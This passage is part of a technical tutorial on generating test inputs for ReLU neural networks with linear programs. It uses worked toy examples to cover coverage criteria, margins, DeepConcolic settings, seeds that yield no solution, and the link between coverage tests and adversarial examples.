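| 3,1 | 0.8 | −1.1228 | switches off |
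| 3,2 | 1.2 | 0.9624 | stays active |
| 3,3 | −0.4 | 0.6416 | switches on |

The new input meets the requirement. It also SS-covers the pair (2,1; 3,3), because neuron 3,3 happens to switch too. A tester can therefore save some LP calls by checking each new input against the whole list of requirements.

The partner that Sun and colleagues picked by hand, (0, −1), lies at distance 1, about twelve times as far away. The closer input is also better evidence about neuron 2,1, because switching that neuron off accounts for about 42% of the fall in u31 (0.8 of 1.9228), compared with about 5% for the hand-picked partner. Even at the smallest possible distance, neuron 2,2 causes more than half of the fall.

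### How large the margin should be

In the example, the smallest distance is (0.4 + m)/5. The divisor is 5, the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients in 4a + b, because moving every coordinate by t changes an affine expression by at most t times that sum.

| Margin on neuron 2,1 | Smallest distance | New input |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.08002 | (0.01998, −0.08002) |
| 0.001 | 0.0802 | (0.0198, −0.0802) |
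| 0.01 | 0.082 | (0.018, −0.082) |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | (0, −0.1) |

A large margin moves the test further from the seed than necessary and can exclude good inputs. For example, neuron 2,3 has a value of −0.1 at the seed, so a margin of 0.2 on that neuron would rule out the seed's own value.

Rounding can erase a very small margin. Tsao and Talbot (2026) point out in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* that computers can't store most real numbers exactly, including simple decimals such as 0.1. Single-precision numbers have 23 bits for the significant digits, and double-precision numbers have 52. If the solver works in double precision and the network in single precision, they can compute different signs for a value very close to zero. Solvers also accept solutions that violate constraints by a tiny amount.

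Ordinary image files round more coarsely, storing each pixel as one of 256 levels spaced 1/255 apart on the scale from 0 to 1. If the toy inputs had to use the same steps, the solution (0.0198, −0.0802) would round to (5/255, −20/255), where 4a + b is exactly zero, and neuron 2,1 would be active again. Rounding moves each coordinate by at most 1/510, so it can change 4a + b by at most 5/510, or about 0.0098. A margin of 0.01 is therefore just enough, and it increases the distance by only 0.002.

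Margins matter less for neurons that stay inactive. At u = 0 the output is zero under either rule, so a small error there doesn't affect later layers. It can still invalidate an SS test, because the coverage count would include the neuron as having switched.

For a neuron that must be active, the constraint u ≥ 0 includes the boundary, so in theory it needs no margin. But the solver may return a solution with u = 0, where the neuron counts as active but outputs zero. Requiring u ≥ m, with a margin m > 0, ensures a positive output.

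### Value changes

The other three pair criteria need only small changes to the program. Under VS, the condition neuron keeps its state, so the tester copies all of layer k and reverses only the decision neuron. With the seed (0.1, 0) and decision neuron 3,1, neuron 2,1 stays active and u31 is 8a + 16b. The smallest distance approaches 1/30, or about 0.033, so neuron 3,1 is easier to switch off when neuron 2,1 stays on.

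A value function for the condition neuron adds a constraint. If the tester also requires u21 to fall to at most half its seed value, the added constraint is 4a + b ≤ 0.2 and the distance rises to 0.04. Sun and colleagues note that such a function can produce better tests but makes the search harder.

For SV and VV, the ratio rule from the ten-network study requires the decision neuron's new value to be at least σ times the old one (2 times for SV, 5 for VV). A ratio of two variables would not be linear. Here, however, the old value is a number that the tester already knows from running the seed. For a positive old value c, the rule is simply

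u(k+1,j) ≥ σ · c

If c is negative, multiplying by it reverses the inequality, and the rule becomes u(k+1,j) ≤ σ · c. In both cases the neuron automatically keeps its sign. If c is zero, the ratio is undefined, so the tester needs another seed or another rule.

Neuron 3,2 has the value 1.2 at the seed, so SV requires a value of at least 2.4 and VV requires at least 6. The table compares the programs for all four criteria when the condition neuron has no value function.

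| Criterion | Neurons that must switch | Constraint on the decision neuron | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS | 2,1 and 3,1 | 14b < 0 | approaches 0.08 |
| VS | 3,1 | 8a + 16b < 0 | approaches 0.033 |
| SV | 2,1 | −12b ≥ 2.4 | 0.2 |
| VV | none | 12a − 9b ≥ 6 | 0.229 |

Solutions can also tie in the SV program. Its constraint forces b to −0.2, but a can take any value from −0.1 up to just below 0.05 without increasing the distance.

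In the 2018 version of the March paper, the procedures for SV and VV reverse the decision neuron's sign. A linear program that combines this reversal with the ratio rule has no solution, because a number at least twice as large as a positive number can't be negative. Since the experiments reached high SV and VV coverage, the code presumably kept the sign, as the 2019 definitions require.

An absolute rule, |u − c| ≥ d, is less convenient because u must be either at least c + d or at most c − d. The tester has to solve one LP for each case and keep the closer result.

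Suppose a VV test requires neuron 3,1, which has the value 0.8 at the seed, to change by at least 0.5. The program for an increase requires 8a + 16b ≥ 1.3 and gives a distance of 0.0625. The program for a decrease requires 8a + 16b ≤ 0.3, together with 8a + 16b ≥ 0 to keep the neuron active. It gives a smaller distance, about 0.021, so the tester keeps its solution. If the condition neuron also had an absolute rule, the tester would have to solve four programs.

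### Keeping or eliminating the neuron variables

The hand calculation replaced every u and v with an expression in a and b. A computer can do the same for a real network, which leaves only the input coordinates and t as variables. The alternative is to keep variables for the neurons and give the solver their equations as constraints.

An intermediate form uses one variable per neuron. An active neuron's v equals its u, and an inactive neuron's v is zero, so the program can leave out v and omit inactive neurons from the next layer's sums. Sun and colleagues seem to have used this form in their experiments. For a pair in the first two hidden layers of the tenth network, they report 862 variables, which is the total for 784 pixels, 76 condition-layer neurons, one decision neuron and t.

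For a pair at the end of the tenth network, eliminating the neuron variables reduces the number of variables from 1,164 to 785. But each neuron's constraint then involves all 784 pixels instead of only the neurons in the previous layer, so the neuron constraints would contain about 297,000 coefficients, compared with at most 82,500 if the variables stay. The difference in coefficients should be even greater in a convolutional network, where each neuron receives input from only a small patch of the previous layer.

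Keeping the variables also makes the program easier to reuse. The equations for u are the same for every seed and requirement, and only the signs and the rules for v change. After substitution, switching one early neuron changes the coefficients of every later neuron that depends on it. In the example, u31 is 8a + 16b under the seed's pattern and 14b once neuron 2,1 is off. A tester who takes the coefficients from the seed's gradient gets 8 and 16, which are wrong for the SS program.

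Substitution is useful for small examples and for checking a solver's answer by hand. For larger problems, it is usually better to keep one variable per neuron.

### One call in pseudocode

The procedure below handles one seed, one neuron pair and one of the four criteria. It uses the ratio rule for SV and VV, and it does not use a value function for the condition neuron. Layer 1 is the input, so v[1,h] is another name for x[h].

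```
find_test(seed, k, i, j, criterion, m, sigma):

    run the network on seed
    state = activation pattern of layers 2 to k
    c     = value of u[k+1,j] at the seed
    if criterion is SS or SV:
        reverse state[k,i]

    minimise t, subject to:

    for each input coordinate h:
        x[h] − seed[h] ≤ t
        seed[h] − x[h] ≤ t
        lowest[h] ≤ x[h] ≤ highest[h]

    for each neuron (p,l) in layers 2 to k:
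        u[p,l] = bias[p,l] + sum over h of weight[p−1,h,l] · v[p−1,h]
        if state[p,l] is active:   u[p,l] ≥ 0,    v[p,l] = u[p,l]
        otherwise:                 u[p,l] ≤ −m,   v[p,l] = 0

    u[k+1,j] = bias[k+1,j] + sum over h of weight[k,h,j] · v[k,h]

    if criterion is SS or VS:
        if c ≥ 0:   u[k+1,j] ≤ −m
        otherwise:  u[k+1,j] ≥ m
    if criterion is SV or VV:
        if c = 0:   return nothing
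        if c > 0:   u[k+1,j] ≥ sigma · c
        if c < 0:   u[k+1,j] ≤ sigma · c

    if the solver finds no solution: return nothing
    run the network on x
    return x if the pair (seed, x) meets the requirement
```

For simplicity, the margin applies to the decision neuron in both directions, but a condition neuron that switches on only has to reach zero. The final run of the network takes little compute and catches both rounding problems and mistakes in the encoding.

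### Setting up DeepConcolic

*Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (Berthier, Sun and colleagues, 2021) explains how to run this kind of search with DeepConcolic, a Python tool that uses the PuLP library to pass linear programs to a separate solver. A short command lists the solvers on the machine. In the tutorial's example there are four, and PuLP selects COIN_CMD with a time limit of ten minutes.

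All four write each program to disk and start a new process to solve it. Berthier and colleagues say that a solver with direct Python bindings, such as IBM's CPLEX, can be significantly faster. CPLEX is the solver listed in the installation notes for *DeepCover*.

The tester gives DeepConcolic a dataset, a trained network in the Keras H5 file format, a folder for the results, a coverage criterion and a distance measure. The criterion and distance measure determine the search method. For SS coverage by linear programming, the options are `--criterion ssclp --norm linf`. The similarly named `ssc` criterion uses a gradient-based search, which can allow a share of the condition neurons to switch together. Its coverage scores are higher partly because this requirement is looser, so they aren't comparable with those from `ssclp`.

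These options affect the LP search most directly.

| Option | Purpose | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `--layers` | layers to cover (for `ssclp`, the decision layers only) | chosen by the tool |
| `--init` | number of correctly classified inputs to start from | 1 |
| `--norm-factor` | largest distance at which the tool accepts a new input | 1/4 |
| `--lb-hard` | lower bound on the distance | 1/255 for images, 1/100 otherwise |
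| `--lb-noise` | largest random addition to that lower bound | 1/10 |

Because of the last two options, DeepConcolic draws a random lower bound on the distance for each LP, so it doesn't always look for the nearest input. For images, the bound is between about 0.004 and 0.104 by default. Berthier and colleagues use it to explore more of the space around each seed. A tester who wants the smallest possible change should set both options to zero.

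A true lower bound on the L∞ distance is one of the "or" conditions that a single LP can't express. The simplest linear substitute is a lower bound on t. In the toy example, t ≥ 0.09 would let the solver return any permitted input within 0.09 of the seed, including the one at 0.0802. The bound stops the objective from favoring the closest input, but doesn't force the solver to return one further away.

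The tutorial demonstrates `ssclp` on a convolutional network for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Starting from 100 images, the tool made ten attempts and generated three tests, none of them adversarial. Two of those tests had L∞ distances of 0.0314 and 0.0588, which are 8/255 and 15/255 after rounding. The other L∞ distances printed for Fashion-MNIST are also multiples of 1/255, which suggests that the tool rounds each new image to whole grey levels. If so, the margin has to be large enough that this rounding does not cancel it.

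The `--rng-seed` option makes the tool's random choices repeatable. Results can still differ between runs because the LP solver may not be deterministic.

In Keras, a ReLU can be a separate layer or part of the layer that computes the weighted sums. DeepConcolic's structural criteria require separate ReLU layers, which the Fashion-MNIST network has. A second network in the tutorial, which recognises human activities from phone sensor data, has the ReLUs built in, so DeepConcolic never receives the negative sums and counts every neuron in those layers as active.

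A single random input gave this second network 99.4% neuron coverage. The LP search then made 100 attempts to cover the remaining neurons and generated no tests. Berthier and colleagues conclude that activation patterns are not suitable for testing this network, but these results come from how the layers were defined. Rebuilding the same network with separate ReLU layers should let the tool read the activation states correctly, without retraining.

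## Choosing seeds and handling programs with no solution

A program with no solution rules out only one activation pattern. The requirement may still be easy to meet from another seed, or it may be impossible for this network. The tester has to find out which, preferably without solving thousands more programs.

### Why a program can fail

Take the pair (2,1; 3,2) in the toy network, under SS coverage and with the usual seed (0.1, 0). Both neurons are active there, so both must switch off. The decision neuron computes

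u32 = 3·v21 + 6·v22 − 5·v23

With neuron 2,1 off and neuron 2,3 still off, only 6·v22 remains in the input to neuron 3,2. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so neuron 3,2 can't switch off, however far the network's input moves.

The seed (0.1, 0.5) has the opposite states for neurons 2,2 and 2,3. Switching neuron 2,1 off now leaves u32 = −5·v23, and the program reduces to 4a + b < 0, b > 0 and b > a. If neither coordinate moves by more than t, 4a + b is at least 0.9 − 5t, so t must exceed 0.18. The distance approaches 0.18 as the input approaches (−0.08, 0.32).

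The table gives the result for each of the six inputs that illustrated the coverage criteria.

| Seed | u32 at the seed | u32 once neuron 2,1 has switched | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 1.2 | 6·v22 | no solution |
| (0, −1) | 12 | 3·v21 + 6·v22 | no solution |
| (0, 1) | −2 | −5·v23 | no solution |
| (0.1, 0.1) | 1.5 | −5·v23 | approaches 0.1 |
| (0.1, −0.1) | 2.1 | 6·v22 | no solution |
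| (0.1, 0.5) | 0.7 | −5·v23 | approaches 0.18 |

At (0, 1), neuron 3,2 starts inactive and would have to switch on, but the −5·v23 term prevents this because v23 stays positive. So four of the six seeds fail even though the requirement is easy to meet. This confirms the limit on Sun and colleagues' "as long as one exists" guarantee.

In this example, SS coverage itself rules out the four seeds. The two inputs must agree on neurons 2,2 and 2,3, and no input that agrees with (0.1, 0) on both can switch the other two neurons. For neurons deeper in a network, a program can also fail because its fixed prefix is more restrictive than SS coverage requires.

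Suppose the toy network had another hidden neuron, 4,1, with u41 = v32 − v31, and the tester wanted an SS test of the pair (3,2; 4,1). At the seed (0.2, −0.09), neuron 4,1 and all of layer 3 are active. The input (0, 1) is a valid partner, because neuron 3,2 is the only one in layer 3 to change sign and neuron 4,1 switches off. But the program also fixes layer 2 to the seed's states, in which neuron 2,3 is inactive. Then u32 = 3·v21 + 6·v22, which can't be negative, so neuron 3,2 can't change sign and the program has no solution.

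The difference can be large in a trained network. For a pair at the end of the tenth network in the ten-network study, SS coverage fixes the signs of 74 neurons besides the pair. The program fixes those and another 303 in the four layers before them.

### Trying more seeds

When a program had no solution, Sun and colleagues (2018) tried another seed. For each neuron pair, they randomly selected up to 40 correctly labelled inputs, one at a time, and stopped when one gave a program with a solution.

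This was enough to cover all but 7,205 of the 131,859 pairs under SS across the ten networks, leaving about 5.5% uncovered. Three of the four networks with five hidden layers account for 6,578 of the uncovered pairs, and two of the three networks with three hidden layers had none.

Sun and colleagues also found that pairs in deeper layers can be harder to cover, and they recommend using more seeds for them. More seeds could help if the 40 they used were unlucky choices, which the longer prefix makes more likely, but not if the pairs are impossible to cover. The published counts don't separate the two cases.

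Forty failures are also fairly weak evidence that a requirement is impossible. If 5% of the available inputs would work as seeds, 40 random draws will all fail about 13% of the time, and if only 1% would work, they will all fail about 67% of the time. Each uncovered pair uses all 40 programs, so the failures take a disproportionate share of the computation.

A tester can reject some seeds without calling the solver. In the toy example, neuron 3,2 has a negative weight only from neuron 2,3, so a seed where neuron 3,2 is active can work only if neuron 2,3 is active too. The tester can check this by running the network once on each candidate. In a layer of 50 or 100 neurons, some active neuron will nearly always have a negative weight, so the check rarely rejects a seed.

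### Impossible requirements

Suppose the toy network's inputs must lie between 0 and 1, as MNIST pixels do. Then 4a + b is never negative, so neuron 2,1 can't switch off, and all three SS requirements with that condition neuron are impossible. Neuron 2,2 always outputs zero because −2b is never positive. Therefore u31 = 2·v21 + v23, so neuron 3,1 can't switch off either, and two more requirements are impossible. Only four of the nine requirements remain, so no test suite can exceed 4/9, or 44%, SS coverage on this network.

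The same calculation works on a network of any size. With inputs between 0 and 1, the lowest value of a neuron in the first hidden layer is its bias plus the sum of its negative weights, and the highest is its bias plus the sum of its positive weights. Applying the ReLU to these limits gives a range for the neuron's output, and the output ranges are used to calculate limits for the next layer. If a neuron's range before the ReLU lies entirely on one side of zero, the tester can remove every requirement that needs the neuron to switch.

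The limits become looser with depth because the calculation assumes that all the neurons in a layer can reach their extreme values at once, which may be impossible. A range that includes both signs therefore doesn't prove that a neuron can switch.

When a program has no solution, many LP solvers can list a small set of constraints that contradict each other, which can help show whether to try another seed. For the seed (0.1, 0) and the pair (2,1; 3,2), the conflict includes v23 = 0, which comes from the seed's pattern, so another seed may work. For inputs between 0 and 1, the constraints a ≥ 0, b ≥ 0 and 4a + b < 0 contradict each other. None of them depends on the seed, so no other seed will help. A listed conflict that involves the seed does not guarantee that another seed will work, because the program may also contain an unlisted conflict that does not depend on the seed.

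In a convolutional network, the tester should also check that the condition neuron is connected to the decision neuron. Berthier and colleagues show one failed SS attempt on their Fashion-MNIST network, for a decision neuron at row 2, column 4 of the second convolutional layer and a condition neuron at row 0, column 0 of the first ReLU layer. Going by the layer sizes they list, that decision neuron receives input only from rows 4 to 13 and columns 8 to 17 of the ReLU layer, so the condition neuron can't affect it. Two inputs could still meet the SS definition if other neurons happened to switch the decision neuron, but they wouldn't show that the condition neuron influenced it.

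### Concolic testing

Random seeds ignore information that the tester already has. Running the network on the existing tests reveals how close each neuron is to switching, and DeepConcolic uses this to choose the next program. Its loop, which Sun and colleagues set out in the concolic paper, starts from one input and a list of requirements:

1. Remove every requirement that the existing tests meet.
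2. Score each combination of an unmet requirement and an existing test, and choose the combination with the highest score.
3. Solve the program for that requirement, with the chosen test as the seed.
4. If the new input lies within a set distance of some input with a known label, add it to the tests and return to step 1.
5. Otherwise, repeat from step 2 until the computing budget for the requirement runs out, then record the requirement as failed.

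The loop ends when every requirement is either met or failed. (The published pseudocode leaves failed requirements in the list that it scores. An implementation has to skip them, or the same combination may come out on top again.)

The score depends on the criterion. For neuron coverage, it is c·u, where u is the neuron's value before the ReLU and c is a constant for its layer. The inactive neuron closest to activating gets the highest score. The constant is necessary because neuron values differ in scale between layers. If the lowest values in two adjacent layers are −10 and −100, a neuron at −2 in the second layer is relatively closer to zero than a neuron at −1 in the first. The tool estimates these constants by running the network on a large sample of inputs.

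For neuron boundary coverage, the score measures how close a neuron is to passing one of its bounds. For SS coverage, the tool takes a decision neuron and picks the condition neuron whose value is closest to zero.

A neuron close to zero is easy to switch by itself, but the program's other constraints may still make it infeasible. With the seed (0.1, 0) and decision neuron 3,1, the SS rule puts condition neuron 2,2 first (its value is 0), then 2,3 (−0.1) and then 2,1 (0.4). Only the program for 2,1, which the previous section worked through, has a solution.

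Each new test can itself serve as a seed, which is the main advantage over using a fixed set of seeds. Suppose the tester's list also includes neuron coverage. Neuron 2,3 is inactive at (0.1, 0), and the nearest input that activates it is (0.05, 0.05). This input also switches neuron 2,2 off, so it has the states required for the pair (2,1; 3,2). An SS program that starts there has a solution at a distance just above 0.05. Together, the two programs meet a requirement that could not be met directly from the original seed. The validity check in step 4 keeps such chains of tests from moving too far from the labelled data.

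### What DeepConcolic covered

Sun and colleagues tested neuron coverage on one MNIST and one CIFAR-10 network, starting each run from a single random image. They allowed 12 hours per run and averaged the results over at least ten runs. For comparison, they ran DeepXplore, which alters an image's lighting, covers part of the image, or blacks out small patches.

| Network | DeepConcolic, L∞ | DeepConcolic, L0 | DeepXplore, best of three |
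|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.60% | 95.91% | 82.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.98% | 98.63% | 83.25% |

The L∞ column contains the linear programming results. The L0 figures, which count how many pixels change, came from a different optimiser. On CIFAR-10, the LP search beat DeepXplore by less than two percentage points, and DeepXplore finished in seconds. DeepXplore needs several networks to compare, and the experimenters used its two default models alongside their own, so its scores may partly reflect that choice.

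Neuron coverage is a weak test of a generator, as the speckled digits showed. For the harder criteria, SS and neuron boundary coverage, Sun and colleagues started from 1,000 images and tested only a subset of the neurons. The evidence for their claim that DeepConcolic achieves good coverage from a single input is therefore its neuron coverage.

The criteria gave very different results in the Fashion-MNIST logs that Berthier and colleagues print. They first ran the LP search for neuron coverage on the first ReLU layer, starting from one image. All ten attempts succeeded, and coverage rose from 37.49% to 37.84%. The layer has 21,632 neurons, so the ten new images activated 75 more of them, although each program targeted only one. The SS run described earlier, with three successes in ten attempts, reached only 0.0034% coverage.

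The looser constraints of a neuron coverage program, which has no prefix to copy in the first layer, probably explain much of the difference.

### Bastani's search inside one region

To measure robustness within the seed's region, Bastani and colleagues keep every hidden neuron in the state it has at the seed. Their program requires the score for a different label to be at least as high as all the others, which is a linear condition inside the region. To save time, they try only the label with the second-highest score at the seed. Rounding aside, the program can overestimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example but can't underestimate it, because closer examples may lie in other regions or have other labels.

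Their most useful contribution for a tester is iterative constraint solving, a faster way to solve such programs. It first solves a smaller program with only the equalities, then adds any inequalities that the solution violates and solves again. A solution that satisfies every inequality is also optimal for the full program, because adding constraints cannot improve the optimum. If the smaller program has no solution, the full program has none either.

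Adding inequalities only when a solution violates them saves work, as the program for the pair (2,1; 3,2) and the seed (0.1, 0.5) shows. Its equalities set v21 and v22 to zero and v23 to u23. The first solution is the seed itself, at distance 0, which violates only one of the four neuron inequalities, the one that requires neuron 2,1 to be off. Adding that inequality with a margin of 0.001 moves the solution to (−0.0802, 0.3198), which satisfies the other three, so the solver never needs them. Bastani and colleagues report that this approach reduced the time per image on their MNIST network from more than two minutes to about 1.5 seconds.

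On LeNet, the linear program found an adversarial example within 20 grey levels out of 255 for 7.15% of the 10,000 MNIST test images. An earlier method that minimises a mixture of distance and classification error found one for 1.32%. A simpler method that takes a single step along the gradient found just one adversarial example in the whole test set.

On a larger CIFAR-10 network, the LP found adversarial examples at a rate of 61.5%, and they were an average of 2.82 grey levels from their seeds, compared with 12.4 for LeNet. All these rates are lower bounds because each search covers only one region and misses any adversarial examples outside it.

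The two methods also gave different results for how much retraining helped. Bastani and colleagues retrained LeNet twice on adversarial examples from the earlier method. The share of images found vulnerable fell from 1.32% to 0.99% when measured with that method, but only from 7.15% to 6.97% when measured with the LP. The network had apparently learned to resist the earlier method without becoming much more robust. Retraining on the LP's examples instead reduced the share to 5.03% when measured with the LP and 1.12% when measured with the earlier method.

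### How far the seed's region extends

Searching only the seed's region makes the most sense if an image and its adversarial counterpart usually lie in the same linear region. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested whether they do using ExactLine, a method that finds every point where the straight line between two inputs crosses from one linear region into another.

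The calculation goes through the network layer by layer. If a neuron's value changes linearly from q at one end of the line to r at the other, it crosses zero −q/(r − q) of the way along. On the line from (0.1, 0) to (0, 1), for example, neuron 2,3 goes from −0.1 to 1 and switches on after 1/11 of the distance. ExactLine cuts the line at each crossing and repeats the calculation on every piece for the next layer.

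Sotoudeh and Thakur drew lines from test images to adversarial versions of them made with the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by the same amount in the direction that increases the classification error. The two ends of each line lay in different regions, with many other regions between them. In one comparison on normally trained networks, the median line towards an adversarial example had 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of length as a line in a random direction.

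The regions also had very different gradients. The gradient at the original image, as an estimate of the gradients further along the line, had an average error of more than 250%.

This weakens but doesn't refute the argument for searching only the seed's region. The fast gradient sign method doesn't look for the nearest adversarial example, so a closer one may lie in the seed's region, as the LP found for 7.15% of the MNIST images. For the other images, failing to find an adversarial example in one region is poor evidence that the network is robust.

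Regions can be very small compared with the distances between images. In three CIFAR-10 networks, region boundaries split the line from a black image to a test image into about 2,600 to 14,100 pieces on average. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples had as few as one-fifth as many pieces for the same change in input, so a single linear program may cover a larger change in these networks.

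ExactLine could also supply new seeds. On the line from (0.1, 0) to (0, 1), the point (0.07, 0.3) has the states required for the pair (2,1; 3,2). A program that starts there has a solution near (−0.046, 0.184). Because the intermediate point has no label, the tester should judge the new input by its distance from the labelled seed, which is about 0.184.

### Moving to neighbouring regions

A tester can also search the regions around the seed in order. Each border of a region comes from one neuron's inequality, and reversing that inequality gives the program for the region on the other side. The wedge around (0.1, 0) has two neighbours, one where neuron 2,2 is off and one where neuron 3,3 is on.

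The search keeps a list of neighbouring regions and solves an LP to find each one's distance from the seed. It repeatedly takes the nearest region off the list, looks for a valid partner in it and adds its neighbours to the list. Once the best partner found is closer to the seed than every region still on the list, no closer partner exists. This holds because the straight line from the seed to the nearest partner passes only through regions at least as close as that partner, so the search will have examined them first.

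The ordinary program had no solution for the pair (3,2; 4,1) and the seed (0.2, −0.09), but this search finds partners at distances approaching 0.188, near (0.012, 0.098). It succeeds because it doesn't require partners to match the seed's states in layer 2.

The drawback is the number of regions. Each region can have as many borders as the network has hidden neurons, and the ExactLine counts suggest that thousands of regions may lie within a modest distance of an image. The tester can still reasonably stop early, which gives up the guarantee but keeps any partner already found.

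### Leaving the pattern free

Mixed-integer programming lets the solver choose the activation pattern. A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here each ReLU gets a variable z that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. If L and U are lower and upper limits on u, with L negative and U positive, four inequalities describe the neuron:

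v ≥ u

v ≥ 0

v ≤ u − L·(1 − z)

v ≤ U·z

When z = 1, the first and third inequalities force v = u, and the second then requires u to be at least zero. When z = 0, the second and fourth force v = 0, and the first then requires u to be at most zero. The range calculation used earlier to identify impossible requirements also gives L and U. If it shows that a neuron can't switch, that neuron needs no z.

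For an SS requirement and a fixed seed, the tester sets z for the neurons in the condition layer and leaves z free in earlier layers. On the blocked pair (3,2; 4,1), this gives the same answer as the search through neighbouring regions. This method doesn't help with the pair (2,1; 3,2) and the seed (0.1, 0), because SS coverage itself rules out that seed.

To decide whether any two inputs can meet a requirement, the program must include two copies of the network, with both inputs as variables. The z values must differ between the copies for the condition and decision neurons and match for the rest of the condition layer. If this program has no solution, the requirement is impossible, subject to the solver's rounding tolerances, and the tester can remove it from the coverage count. If the program has a solution, the tester still needs a correct label for one of the inputs, and can get it by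 requiring that input to lie close to a labelled image.

Mixed-integer programs can take exponential time to solve in the worst case. Sun and colleagues (2018) mention mixed-integer methods only in passing, and say that constraint-solving approaches are limited to networks with a few hundred hidden neurons. Their own ten networks are about that size. Solving a mixed-integer program for every neuron pair in the tenth network would probably have been impractical, but solving one for each of the 3,143 pairs that its SS tests left uncovered would have been more manageable.

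A compromise is to leave only a few neurons free, for example the ten in the prefix whose values at the seed are closest to zero. These neurons are the most likely to switch when the input moves slightly. Ten free neurons allow at most 1,024 patterns, and the solver can usually rule out many of them without examining each one.

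## Keeping perturbations small while meeting coverage requirements

When a linear program has a solution, its objective keeps the new input close to the seed, but the coverage requirement forces it some distance away. The greater that distance, the less safely the tester can assume that the seed's label still applies.

### What each added requirement costs

Let B be the set of inputs that a program allows, and let A be the set that remains after the tester adds a constraint. Every input in A is also in B, so

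smallest distance over A ≥ smallest distance over B.

The two are equal if an input at B's smallest distance already satisfies the new constraint. If A is empty, the program has no solution.

The toy network shows how the distance grows. From the seed (0.1, 0), neuron 3,1 has to switch off while neurons 2,2 and 2,3 keep their states. The tester first leaves neuron 2,1 unconstrained, then requires larger and larger changes in its value, which is 0.4 at the seed.

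| Required change in neuron 2,1 | Smallest distance | Nearest input, or its limit |
|---|---|---|
| none | just over 0.033 | (0.067, −0.033) |
| at least 0.1 | just over 0.033 | (0.067, −0.033) |
| at least 0.2 | 0.04 | (0.06, −0.04) |
| at least 0.3 | 0.06 | (0.04, −0.06) |
| switches off | just over 0.08 | (0.02, −0.08) |

The row for 0.1 costs nothing extra, because the nearest input already lowers neuron 2,1 by about 0.167. After that, every further 0.1 adds 0.02 to the distance, since moving both coordinates by t lowers 4a + b by 5t. (Raising neuron 2,1 instead takes a larger perturbation in every row.)

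The first row is the VS test for neuron 3,1 and the last is the SS test for the pair (2,1; 3,1). SS tests do not always lie further away than VS tests, because VS forbids the switch that SS requires, so neither set of inputs contains the other. This ordering is guaranteed here only because the first row allows neuron 2,1 either state. From the seed (0, −1), for example, the SS program for the same pair has a solution at a distance of 0.667, but the VS program has none.

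The smallest distance also depends on the seed. For the previous section's pair (2,1; 3,2), one seed has a partner about 0.1 away, while another seed's is about 0.18 away. Stopping at the first seed that works, as Sun and colleagues did, can therefore almost double the distance. A tester who wants small perturbations can solve the program for every seed and keep the closest partner, but this takes many more LP calls.

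### The distance rule that the experiments left out

The same argument applies in reverse when a tester drops a constraint. The 2018 definitions of VS and VV include a distance rule for the condition neuron's layer. Sun and colleagues intended this rule to keep the change in that layer small, so that the two inputs would share a correct label, but they ran the experiments without it.

For a given set of seeds, limiting how much the outputs in a layer may change cannot raise coverage or reduce the distances. In the toy network, the nearest VS test for neuron 3,1 is at a distance of 0.033 and changes the output of neuron 2,1 by 0.167. If no output in that layer may change by more than 0.1, the smallest distance rises to about 0.043, and with a limit of 0.08 there is no solution. The study set no such limit, so its VS scores, 100% on nine networks and 99.1% on the other, are upper bounds on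 what the same seeds could have given with one.

The 2019 definitions reverse the rule and require the condition neuron to change significantly. The experiments leave this version unspecified, so a test can count as covering a pair even if the condition neuron has not changed. At the nearest VS input, for example, both coordinates have fallen by the same amount, so neuron 2,3, which computes −a + b, is still at exactly −0.1, yet the test counts as covering the pair (2,3; 3,1).

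The VS results show that almost every decision neuron can switch while the whole layer before it keeps its signs, but they are not evidence about individual condition neurons. The effect of a rule on the adversarial rates is harder to guess. An upper limit might exclude some of the tests that change the label, while a minimum change would move tests further from the original inputs and might well produce more label changes.

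### The nearest covering input is not the nearest adversarial example

The linear program minimises the distance between the original input and a new input that meets a coverage requirement. It places no condition on the label, so the solver does not favour inputs that the network misclassifies.

We need the toy network's output weights to see the difference, but Sun and colleagues do not give them. Suppose its two output scores are v31 and v32. At the seed they are 0.8 and 1.2, so the network chooses label 2.

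| Input | Distance from the seed | Score 1 | Score 2 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VS test, near (0.067, −0.033) | 0.033 | 0 | 1.1 | 2 |
| SS test, (0.0198, −0.0802) | 0.0802 | 0 | 0.9624 | 2 |
| label boundary, (0.033, 0.067) | 0.067 | 0.433 | 0.433 | tie |

Just past the last point, the network switches to label 1, so there is an adversarial example closer to the seed than the SS test is. The SS program can't find it because both coverage tests lower b, and here the label changes only when b rises. Bastani and colleagues' search would also miss it, because it lies outside the seed's linear region.

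A tester can add a label constraint to the program, but it takes more than one extra line. The scores depend on every hidden layer, so the program has to include the neurons that a coverage program omits, each with a fixed state. For a pair in the first two hidden layers of the tenth network, that means 301 more hidden neurons and ten output scores. If c is the correct label and j is a wrong one, the constraint itself is

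score(j) ≥ score(c) + m

where m is again a small margin. A digit classifier has nine wrong labels, and "any of them will do" is an "or" condition, so the tester has to solve nine programs and keep the closest solution. Bastani and colleagues' shortcut of trying only the second-highest label reduces this to one program.

Copying the states of the extra neurons from the seed can make the coverage requirement impossible to meet, even without a constraint on the label. In the SS example, neurons 2,1 and 2,3 are off, so u33 is −8b. Since b has to be negative, neuron 3,3 must switch on, and a program that kept it off would have no solution. It is safer to solve the coverage program first, run the network on its solution and copy the remaining states from that run.

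SS-covering a pair and changing the label are sometimes incompatible. The SS test turns neuron 3,1 off, which makes score 1 zero, while score 2 is −12b and therefore positive, so no partner for this seed can do both.

Activating neuron 2,3 is a case where both goals can be met. The nearest input that activates it is (0.05, 0.05), at a distance of 0.05, and the network still chooses label 2 there. Adding the label constraint, with the other states taken from that input, moves the solution to the adversarial example at just over 0.067. (The program can leave out neuron 3,3, which does not affect the scores in this example.)

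Requiring a label change in every linear program would therefore reduce coverage and make the perturbations larger. Sun and colleagues avoid this by comparing labels only after the solver has returned an input. A tester who also wants the closest adversarial examples should run a separate search for them and report its results separately.

### Why minimal tests sit on boundaries

At the smallest distance from the seed, at least one constraint must be exactly at its limit. If a solution satisfied every constraint with room to spare, the tester could move it slightly towards the seed and reduce the distance without violating any of them.

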